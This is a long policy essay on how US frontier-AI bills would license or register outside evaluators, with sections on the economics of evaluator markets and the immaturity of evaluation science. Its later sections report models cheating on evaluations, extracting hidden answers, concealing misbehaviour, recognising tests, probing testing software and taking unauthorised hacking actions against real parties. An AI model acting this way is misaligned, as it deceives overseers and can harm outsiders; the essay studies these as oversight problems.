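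Even sympathetic readers want changes. Carson objects that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model, weighing the costs and benefits themselves. The Canary Institute regrets the loss of the June draft's protection for whistleblowers, who might be the first to report that an IVO had missed something. Germer (2026), writing from the accounting profession in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late unless verification is truly independent and companies record each decision as they make it. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years. It doesn't require developers to record their safety decisions as they make them, so an IVO may have to reconstruct the decisions behind a rushed release from memories and old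 messages.

The bill has moved slowly since July. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pressed for a committee session in September to amend it. He wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. On 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. At least 11 other AI bills may have been competing for attention. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

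There is no sign of a vote on the FRONTIER Act since then. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law in the next four weeks, before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it lapses, Obernolte and Trahan will have to reintroduce it, which would at least let them repair the adequacy test and fund the office.

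## Anthropic's draft bill: registration without a licence

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would make developers submit their models and practices to outside evaluators, but only the FRONTIER Act would require those evaluators to hold a licence. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that, under the draft, evaluators could certify their own fitness and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.

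Evaluators would register with Commerce (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce. These rules on evaluators' conduct are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, but under the draft no official would decide whether an evaluator knew how to do the work.

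That matters because Commerce could not block a model itself after a bad report. It would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, defined much as in the FRONTIER Act. The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. Commerce would need good evidence, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that the developer's chosen evaluator would probably be the government's only observer inside the company. The 72-hour rule doesn't help if that evaluator fails to notice the risk.

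The states could not fill the gap either, because the draft would override their laws on third-party evaluation, public disclosure and incident reporting.

### The "qualified independent evaluator" of June

The draft grew out of the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), a June 2026 policy paper that treated evaluators differently. The framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of the law's enactment, each company would have to start regularly engaging "at least one qualified independent evaluator".

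The evaluator would receive the developer's unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models, and could question the company. It would then publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer's main claims about risk. It would have to protect confidential information, but could otherwise publish what it liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated it.

The framework leaves "qualified" undefined and calls on governments to publish standards for evaluators, explore a licensing system, and help fund the field so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. The Massachusetts amendment, which Anthropic supports, follows this list closely. Under the framework, a government agency could decide whether an evaluator is qualified enough for its work to count by requiring a licence, setting standards, rating evaluators, or assessing each evaluator's qualifications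 individually. Evaluators would certify their own independence but not their competence, and might have to support that certification by disclosing their funding, shareholdings, board seats and past employment.

Anthropic had anticipated the main objection to its later draft. The framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the evaluator that will demand the least and report most generously. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random when the stakes are high. Random assignment would remove the developer's choice of evaluator altogether, which the FRONTIER Act does not do.

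Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further towards licensing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that either a government agency or private organisations "authorized and inspected by the government" should test them. He called the second arrangement a "regulatory markets" approach, the term used by Hadfield and by Anthropic's Jack Clark. This arrangement would effectively license the private organisations, since they would need the government's authorisation to test models.

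Sometime between June and October, the plan to have an official judge evaluators was dropped. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, later said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language. That description fits the duty to hire an evaluator, but not the provisions on who may be one.

### The case for leaving evaluators unlicensed

There is a respectable argument for the draft's design, although Anthropic has made only parts of it.

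Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist" but still wants developers to engage outsiders within six months. Registration suits that timetable, because a university group with a new method for detecting deceptive models could register and look for a client. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same group would need a licence first. Several generations of models might come out before the first licensed assessment, so a mediocre evaluation next summer could be more useful than waiting until 2029 for an excellent one.

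The argument that official methods become outdated comes mainly from others. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, observes that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If Commerce has no standard, it can't hold evaluators to an outdated one, and they can use a better test as soon as they develop it. Amodei's essay recalls that Anthropic had a more general version of this worry in 2023 and 2024, when it feared that early legislation would impose pointless requirements and miss the real risks. But Amodei gives this as the reason Anthropic used to prefer transparency laws, and says the time has come for binding rules. The framework also calls for an agency to keep its guidance current as the technology advances, so the agency would need the power to issue guidance.

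Critics of licensing argue that evaluators and developers cannot capture a licensing office that does not exist. This is true, but developers would still choose and pay their evaluators.

The last reason is the fear that a hostile government would revoke an evaluator's licence to hurt a developer that relies on that evaluator. Anthropic has more cause than most to consider this. The government put it on a national security blacklist for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Quartz. In June 2026, US export controls led the company to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Claims Journal, 2026).

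Anthropic raises political abuse only when discussing the power to block models. Its framework would forbid the agency to favour or punish a developer for reasons unrelated to the model's risks, and would give developers a quick route to court. Critics see a fear of political abuse in the rest of the draft too. Hashim calls the bill the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious executive branch that has targeted it.

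This fear gives only limited support to self-certification. An export control hurt Anthropic in June, and an unlicensed evaluator would not have protected the company from it. Cimino confirmed that the draft leaves export controls and other national security powers in place. Officials could also abuse a register, unless the law stopped them from refusing or removing names at will. A licence does give the government one more power it could misuse, but a quick right of appeal would limit the misuse while still letting the licensing body reject incompetent applicants.

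### Competing to be the least bothersome

Charlie Bullock, who had praised the revised FRONTIER Act, objected to the draft, arguing that without standards or licences, auditors will inevitably compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Economists have studied a similar problem since 1970, when George Akerlof published *The Market for "Lemons"*. His main example was used cars. The seller knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon") but the buyer doesn't, so the buyer will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find this price too low and keep them. The average car on sale gets worse, buyers lower their offers, and more of the better cars leave the market. In the extreme case nobody trades, even though many buyers would pay a fair price for a good car.

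The same thing can happen to evaluators. Suppose a careful evaluation costs $3 million and a careless one costs $500,000. The careful one is worth $4 million to a developer because it finds faults that would be expensive to fix later. The careless one is worth $1 million because it satisfies the law. If developers could tell the two apart, they would hire the careful evaluator for between $3 million and $4 million, and both sides would gain.

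Now suppose that they can't, because every evaluator on the register has certified that it is competent. If half of the evaluators are careful, a developer choosing blindly can expect to receive:

(0.5 × $4 million) + (0.5 × $1 million) = $2.5 million

It won't pay more than that. The careful evaluator leaves because it can't work for less than $3 million. Developers soon realise that only careless evaluators are left and lower their offers to $1 million at most. The careless evaluators still make a profit at that price, and the careful evaluation never takes place.

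With these numbers, careful evaluators could survive as long as they made up at least two-thirds of all evaluators, because developers would then pay $3 million. But at that price a careless evaluator would make a profit of $2.5 million on each job, which would attract more careless evaluators until the careful share fell below two-thirds. This would happen quickly because the draft allows quick entry, which is its great advantage.

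Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) extended the analysis by asking when a minimum quality standard would improve such a market. Each low-quality seller who enters lowers average quality, which reduces the price buyers will offer everyone else. The new seller doesn't bear that loss, so too many low-quality sellers enter. A standard that excludes the worst of them can therefore make buyers and the remaining sellers better off.

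A licensing requirement can also do harm, because it reduces the supply of evaluators and costs money to meet. In the example, a careless evaluation creates a gain of $500,000, which is its value of $1 million minus its cost. A careful one creates a gain of $1 million. A licence that excluded careless evaluators would therefore be worthwhile only if it added less than $500,000 to the cost of each evaluation. If it added more than $1 million, careful evaluators could no longer cover their costs and developers would have nobody to hire. These figures count only the gains to the developer and the evaluator. The public has the most to lose from a missed danger, so including it could justify a more expensive licence.

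Leland found that a standard is more likely to help when buyers care a great deal about quality, low-quality work has little value, good quality is cheap to provide, and demand does not fall much when the price rises. Frontier evaluation fits some of these conditions well. A careless evaluation is worth very little to the public, and a developer legally required to hire an evaluator won't stop because the fee has doubled. But good evaluation is expensive because few people can do the work.

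The model also depends on a licensor who can recognise quality. If the official can't tell careful evaluators from careless ones either, a licence raises everyone's costs without changing the mix of the two. Leland also warned that a profession allowed to set its own standard may set it too high or too low. So the economics shows that letting all evaluators certify themselves is likely to go wrong and that a licence would help if run competently, but not that Congress should license evaluators now.

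### When the buyer prefers a careless evaluator

An important difference between Bullock's argument and Akerlof's is that buyers of used cars want good cars, whereas a developer may not want a good evaluation, even though it might well be able to recognise one.

Take a developer that wants only to satisfy the law, and assume that it can tell the two evaluators apart perfectly. Hiring the careful one costs an extra $2.5 million in fees. That is trivial for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, about 0.05 per cent of it. But a careful evaluator is also more likely to find something that delays a release. If a delay would cost $50 million and the careful evaluator is 10 percentage points more likely to cause one, it costs the developer another $5 million on average:

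$2.5 million + (0.1 × $50 million) = $7.5 million

The developer will choose the careless evaluator, and better information only makes that evaluator easier to find. The extra fee is also a smaller burden than the bother, so Bullock's prediction about bother is more worrying than the one about price.

Not every developer would behave like this. Anthropic has given METR far more access than any law requires, and a company that wants to find its own faults could still hire METR under the draft. But a legal duty to hire an evaluator is aimed mainly at companies that would rather not hire one, and those companies would benefit most from a lenient evaluator on an official register. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

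The result changes if someone other than the developer, such as an insurer, can judge the work and make the developer care about its quality. If insurers could recognise a careful evaluation and cut the developer's premium by more than $7.5 million for it, the developer would want the careful evaluator. Insurers do something like this for buildings, where they have long records of fires and can see which precautions prevent them, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes yet.

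A regulator could play the same role without issuing licences. If Commerce could reject a poor evaluation and make the developer commission another, hiring a careless evaluator would no longer save the developer money. The June framework proposed essentially this by letting an agency find that an evaluator was unqualified or had not had enough time or access. The October draft's ban on standards for evaluators removes the obvious basis for such a finding.

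Lawsuits might also help. Cimino says the draft preserves state common law on liability, so a developer that expected to face a jury after a disaster would have some reason to want an evaluation that could withstand questioning. Liability works better for moderate harms than for enormous ones, because no company can pay for a catastrophe and victims might not be able to trace the harm to the evaluator's mistake.

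Perhaps the best reply to Bullock is that evaluators have reputations to protect. The frontier market has a handful of developers and not many more evaluators, and many researchers and journalists watch all of them. An evaluator that approved everything would be noticed, and large business customers might come to distrust a developer that used it. Nonprofits with charitable funding can also keep doing careful work at prices that would drive a commercial firm out, provided that developers choose them. However, outsiders usually see the published review and not the evidence behind it, so they can't easily tell whether a review that reports no serious problems reflects a safe model or a lazy evaluator. Reputation would probably expose the worst evaluators within a few years but have trouble separating the adequate from the good. Audits of hiring software in New York City and of factory pollution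 in Gujarat, India, provide some evidence on how auditors behave in such markets.

### Rules that only Congress could change

Another objection is that the bill would not let Commerce set standards for evaluators, either in the first year, when there might be little to put in them, or later. Because the bill would also override state laws on the subject, only a new act of Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim finds it indefensible for Anthropic to propose this when its co-founder Jack Clark has said that AI might become able to improve itself without human help as soon as next year.

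Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, made the same complaint. Purser argued that if Congress overrides many state safety laws, it should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

This objection also weakens the best argument for the draft. If evaluation methods are changing too fast for an official standard, Commerce should wait before setting one, or set a loose one and revise it often, but it should still have the power to set one. Without that power, the absence of a standard would be fixed in law. Suppose that in 2028 evaluators agree that any serious biological test must include a version of the model without safeguards. Under the draft, Commerce could not require this, and an evaluator that skipped the step could stay on the register.

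The design would be better if it kept registration and dropped the ban. Evaluators could begin work at once, and Commerce could add requirements as the field settled on them, but would have to review each requirement after about a year. This is compatible with the June framework's cautious phrase about "exploring" a licensing system and with most of what Anthropic's critics want.

### Anthropic's reply

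Anthropic at first defended the draft. A spokesperson said it included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A few days after the leak, Cimino published a longer reply, which Mowshowitz quotes. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework written as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted in law.

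Cimino conceded most on state law, saying Anthropic would rewrite the bill's language on overriding state laws to make clearer that states keep an important role in areas such as "standards for independent evaluators" and a developer's ability to shut down a model. Cimino added that some members of Congress will not vote for a bill that leaves the states entirely free, so Anthropic also had to address their concerns.

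This would be an improvement. Illinois could continue to demand "demonstrated competence", and Massachusetts, if its amendment passes, could publish its qualification standards and try out a licence. It would also partly answer Purser, because a state can usually revise a standard sooner than Congress can pass a law. The strictest large state might set the standard for the country, since a developer would rather hire one evaluator that every state accepts than a different one for each.

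The division of labour would also be odd, because evaluators would register with a federal department that could not question their competence, while state officials with less technical help and no access to classified information about weapons could. States might define competence differently, which is the fragmentation that OpenAI complained about in Massachusetts. If Anthropic accepts that some government should set standards for evaluators, it is hard to see why the Commerce Department, which already contains CAISI and its testers, should be the one government body forbidden to do so. Mowshowitz thought the reply was better than a defence of the original wording but still unacceptable, because Anthropic had always said that Congress should override state law only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and this was not one.

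In September, before the leak, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The essay compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is imperfect because a bank does not select its own supervisor. On 30 November, Amodei proposed five broader principles for legislation, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists them as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Embedding an evaluator gives it much better evidence, but it also makes the choice of evaluator more important,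 because a lenient evaluator working inside the company would look very reassuring.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the draft. He said the team had gone beyond its task by turning a set of legislative concepts into a complete document, and that the language on overriding state law was too broad. The article does not mention self-certification or the ban on federal standards for evaluators.

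Amodei also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. If that position is still the June framework, Anthropic wants official standards for evaluators and remains open to a licence. It could then correct the draft by restoring its earlier proposals. It will soon have a chance to do so, as Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and Amodei plans to lobby in person on AI policy over the coming months.

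## Whether evaluation methods are mature enough to license

The FRONTIER Act would require an official to judge whether evaluators are competent. The official can do this only if good evaluations differ from bad ones in ways that somebody can check. Competence is easy to judge in a laboratory that tests drinking water. The concentration of lead is a defined quantity, and repeated measurements of the same sample give nearly the same figure, whether the same laboratory or another one makes them. Doctors also know roughly how much harm a given concentration does to a child.

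Frontier evaluation does not yet fully meet any of these conditions. In its October 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) judged the science "too nascent" for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe. This is weaker evidence against licensing evaluators than it looks, because it concerned certifying models. An evaluator could be licensed without being able to certify that a system is safe, just as a doctor can be licensed without being able to promise any patient good health.

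UK AISI's present view is mixed. In July 2026 it helped publish international guidance for outside evaluators, which suggests that it considers parts of the work settled enough to teach. In the same month, its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warned that faster releases may leave evaluators too little time for the checks needed for a high-confidence result. Its May report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, examines how advances in AI could weaken oversight, including pre-release audits.

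### Defining what a test measures

The July guidance came from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators first write down exactly what they want to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, and what they are leaving out. They should then justify their belief that the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures that ability. A multiple-choice test on viruses may lack construct validity if the evaluator wants to know whether a model could rescue a failing experiment, because the test may measure memory for textbook facts instead.

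A licensor could examine applicants on all of this, but the guidance covers only automated tests that someone else has already written. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of a model's tendencies, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and the interpretation of results. It also leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other documents. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would need to handle nearly all of these. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the network's next guidance.

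METR's time horizon is one of the better-defined quantities in the field. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, has the model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

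Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent. If a model had a horizon of eight hours and β were 1, it would complete 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks.

The horizon is precisely defined, but it measures a narrower range of ability than its name suggests, because most of the tasks involve software and research. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, and estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. An official who took a horizon of eight hours as a measure of general ability would be badly mistaken.

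### Repeating a test

In 2025 the network published the results of its third joint testing exercise, which aimed to study testing methods rather than rank models. Institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia gave two AI models hacking puzzles from two public collections, with ten attempts at each puzzle. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in one collection (57 per cent) on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did the same with 39 (49 per cent).

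A result from a single attempt is therefore close to worthless for many puzzles. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a puzzle each time. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent

An evaluator that allowed one attempt would probably report that the model can't solve the puzzle, and one that allowed ten would probably report that it can. The ten-attempt result is the better guide to misuse because criminals can usually try again, but a company that wants a job done correctly the first time should care about the one-attempt result. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises count a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. They also found that the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so evaluators can reduce this source of error with only about five attempts per puzzle.

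Small differences in set-up also changed the scores. Rewording the instructions to include a worked example cut one model's success rate on the 79 puzzles from 56.5 to 50.8 per cent. A setting that controls the randomness of the output had a large effect on one model and little on the other. The two published accounts of the exercise differ on which model was more affected. Seah and colleagues name Model E, while UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names Model F. The models also ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the puzzles they failed. They might have found a way around those faults, but some of the failures may have been due to the faults rather than to the models' limitations.

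A different problem for METR is that its tasks are becoming too easy. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, and METR estimated the model's horizon at between 5 and 66 hours. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy", Understanding AI reported. METR now warns that its present tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

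The statistical model matters less than the supply of hard tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping the length of tasks at eight hours lowers the estimated horizon by only 10 to 15 per cent. METR could narrow the ranges around its estimates by writing longer tasks, but a task that takes an expert a month is expensive to write and check, and models may learn to complete it soon afterwards.

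### Models that cheat or recognise the test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but couldn't settle on a figure, because the estimate depended mainly on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

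| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its normal rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is over five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores and the general trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgment was reasonable, but OpenAI had supplied those scores.

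Every model that UK AISI checked for cheating in its hacking tests tried to cheat at least sometimes. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers outside the exercise and probed the testing software for answers. In one test, which the institute had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's systems, and set off a security alert. When UK AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Written reasoning is also becoming less useful as evidence, because models can do a great deal, including cheat, without writing about it.

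UK AISI reads the transcripts of the tests it publishes and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated those results. This shows that careful evaluators can cope with cheating for now. A licensor could also usefully check whether an evaluator looks for cheating, since one that doesn't can't know what its scores mean.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. In an April 2026 experiment listed in *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent inferred one human operator's identity, reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research and identified the institute by name, which gave it good reason to suspect a test.

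Repeating a test doesn't show whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars produced clean and repeatable results in official laboratories because their software detected the test and cut emissions. Researchers discovered the higher emissions by driving the cars on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. A licensor could ask whether an evaluator looks for signs of test awareness, but would struggle to say how much awareness would invalidate a result.

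### Agreement between evaluators

Two honest evaluators could have published estimates of 11 hours and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how they counted cheating. A licensor could prevent this by requiring everyone to count cheating as failure, as METR normally does. That rule suits a test of programming skill, but in a test of hacking it might discard the most alarming evidence, because a model that breaks into the grading software has demonstrated the ability being tested.

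Evaluators often save labour by using a second AI model to grade what the tested model did. The joint exercise tested this practice on about 1,500 tasks, in nine languages, that involved fraud or sensitive information. Some tasks contained an openly harmful request, such as one for a fake passport, while others paired an innocent request with a file containing hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger. The two AI judges disagreed with the human graders in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient.

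Suppose human graders would pass 40 out of 100 transcripts, which was roughly the rate in English. An AI judge that disagreed on 23 of them and always erred towards leniency would pass 63, making the model look much safer than it was. If the judge erred equally in both directions, it would pass about 40, so the total would be about right despite 23 wrong verdicts. The true disagreement may be larger than the exercise found, because the human graders could see the AI judges' verdicts while they worked.

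The exercise can't show whether independent evaluators would reach the same conclusion about a model. In the fraud part, Singapore ran the main tests and the other countries mostly graded the results. In the hacking part, the institutes agreed on a common set-up and divided the variations among themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, each IVO would choose its own methods, so two IVOs would have many more reasons to disagree. The best way to find out would be to give several evaluators the same model, forbid them to confer, and compare their reports. A licensor could run this test before granting any permanent licence.

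### What evaluators can see, and for how long

Evaluators may disagree simply because they had different access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into access to the model itself, information about it, and time to test it. Access to the model ranges from sending it questions and reading the answers to inspecting its internal workings and retraining it. Deeper access makes an evaluator less likely to miss a dangerous ability, which is the most worrying kind of error. More time also helps the evaluator avoid exaggerating a danger, because it can try to reproduce a surprising result before publishing it.

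According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2024, UK AISI had planned to spend one to two weeks on even its lightest, automated evaluations, including quality checks and a report. Its most thorough evaluations can take several weeks. The automated tests alone would take only a few days, so an evaluator with less than a week would probably have to shorten the quality checks.

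Contracts can limit what evaluators publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

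Fixing these weaknesses doesn't require a scientific discovery. The FRONTIER Act's access rules would help IVOs. Congress could grant the same access to unlicensed evaluators, but developers would have reason to object because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, an evaluator might misuse a version of the model that lacks safeguards or carry one company's secrets to another.

Accidents are possible too. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. If a government institute with a large technical staff can lose control of a test, so can a new private evaluator. The more access the law gives evaluators, the stronger the case for vetting their security, however immature their methods are. Officials could vet security without deciding which test of biological knowledge is best.

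### From a test score to a risk

The link between test results and harm is the weakest part of the science. In 2024 UK AISI wrote that evaluators cannot turn results into risk assessments without detailed models of how a capability could lead to harm. For example, they need to know who might attempt an attack, which step is hardest for that person, and whether the AI helps with that step. When the institute later published a report on trends in frontier AI, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the findings as results from controlled tests, not an assessment of today's real-world risks.

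Some invented figures show how much a good test can leave unknown. Suppose that evaluators established beyond doubt that a model raises a novice's chance of making a biological weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. If ten novices a year made the attempt, the model would add:

10 × 0.0002 = 0.002 weapons a year

That is one every 500 years. If 1,000 novices tried, it would add one every five years. The test result is the same in both cases. The difference comes from the number of novices who try, which intelligence agencies may be able to estimate but no test of a model can measure. Real tests also don't produce figures as clear as the first two. Evaluators can't ask novices to build a weapon, so they test them on harmless tasks that they hope are similar.

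Sometimes it isn't clear whether an evaluation result is reassuring or worrying. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported the incidents, since this meant OpenAI would probably notice something worse. METR said that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. A standard that required a low rate of detected misbehaviour would reward models that hid their misbehaviour well along with models that behaved well.

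This is a serious problem for the FRONTIER Act's licence because an IVO must judge whether a developer has reduced risk to an acceptable level. It is much less serious for a licence that only covers measuring and reporting what a model can do.

### The freezing argument

Critics of licensing fear that an approved test would stay in use after it stopped being informative. The history of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how quickly a test can become outdated. The benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments, where it must work out the rules and the goal. It measures capability rather than catastrophic risk, but UK AISI has suggested using general benchmarks to decide when a new model needs closer examination, so an outdated benchmark could still affect safety testing.

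When the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) in March, humans could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent in the standard set-up and 100 per cent in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

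Now suppose that the FRONTIER Act had become law on 31 March 2026 and that the government had met every deadline.

| Date | ARC-AGI-3 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Launch; the best models score under 1 per cent | The president signs the act |
| September 2026 | | Licensing rules due on the 27th; first IVO licensed the same day |
| November 2026 | A model scores 100 per cent in an adapted set-up | Developers still have ten months to retain an IVO |
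| September 2027 | | Last day for developers to retain an IVO |
| March 2028 | | First assessment due from an IVO retained on the last day |

An applicant drafting its plan in the summer of 2026 might reasonably have promised extra tests for any model that scored above 20 per cent. But a leading model would have passed that mark long before a developer had to hire the applicant, and the score would soon have been no help in deciding which models needed extra tests.

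Tests of dangerous abilities face similar pressure. In May 2026, UK AISI reported that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every few months. If that length doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in the two years between the act's signing and the first assessment in this timetable. An evaluator would have to keep adding harder tasks just to find the limit of what the models could do.

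A testing rule can become outdated without anyone noticing, whereas everyone can see when a model scores 100 per cent on a test. In the 2025 joint exercise, the institutes limited each attempt at a hacking puzzle to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes, so an official would have had excellent evidence for writing the 2.5 million limit into a regulation.

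UK AISI warned at the time that the finding might not apply to more capable models. In July 2026, it reported that letting agents use more computing changed both their measured abilities and how fast those abilities appeared to be improving. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An evaluator that followed a rule based on the 2025 result might therefore understate what the newest models could do while reporting full compliance with the official method. NAAIMES still lists it as an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

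The FRONTIER Act would put such numbers in each IVO's approved plan rather than in the statute, which is the flexibility that Fathom praises. The freezing argument would be much weaker if an IVO could change the numbers within days and explain the change afterwards, but not if each change needed approval.

### What a licence could certify already

A government can set requirements for evaluators without choosing their tests. The EU's code of practice similarly requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible but lets the evaluator decide how to achieve this. A licence could certify that an evaluator is competent, independent of the company it examines, and honest about its findings.

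Competence is the hardest of these to check when experts disagree about methods, but a licensor can test it directly instead of relying on diplomas. An accreditation body can test a water laboratory by sending it a sample with a known amount of lead. Similarly, a licensor could hide an ability or an unwanted behavior in an AI model, give the model to the applicant, and see whether the applicant finds it. UK AISI has already used this kind of exercise, called an auditing game, to compare ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform. The licensor could change what it hides every few months and let applicants use any method.

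Passing such an exam would be better evidence of skill than a written plan, though it wouldn't prove that the evaluator could find flaws that arose naturally. Planted flaws may be easier to find, and evaluators might learn to look for the kinds that examiners tend to plant. The exam would also need a licensor with its own technical staff. The FRONTIER Act provides none, which is a stronger argument against that bill than against licensing itself.

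Honest reporting is easier to judge. A licensor could check an applicant's past reports for how many attempts it gave the model, whether anyone read the transcripts, how uncertain the figures were and what the developer refused to show. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol would do well by these standards because it explains exactly why it contains no usable time horizon. The FRONTIER Act moves in this direction by requiring the lead assessor to certify that each report is accurate and omits nothing material. But it also calls for a judgment, at least every six months, on whether the developer's precautions are adequate. Regulations should make clear that "we could not tell" is an acceptable finding, because a licence could otherwise push evaluators to express more confidence than their tests support.

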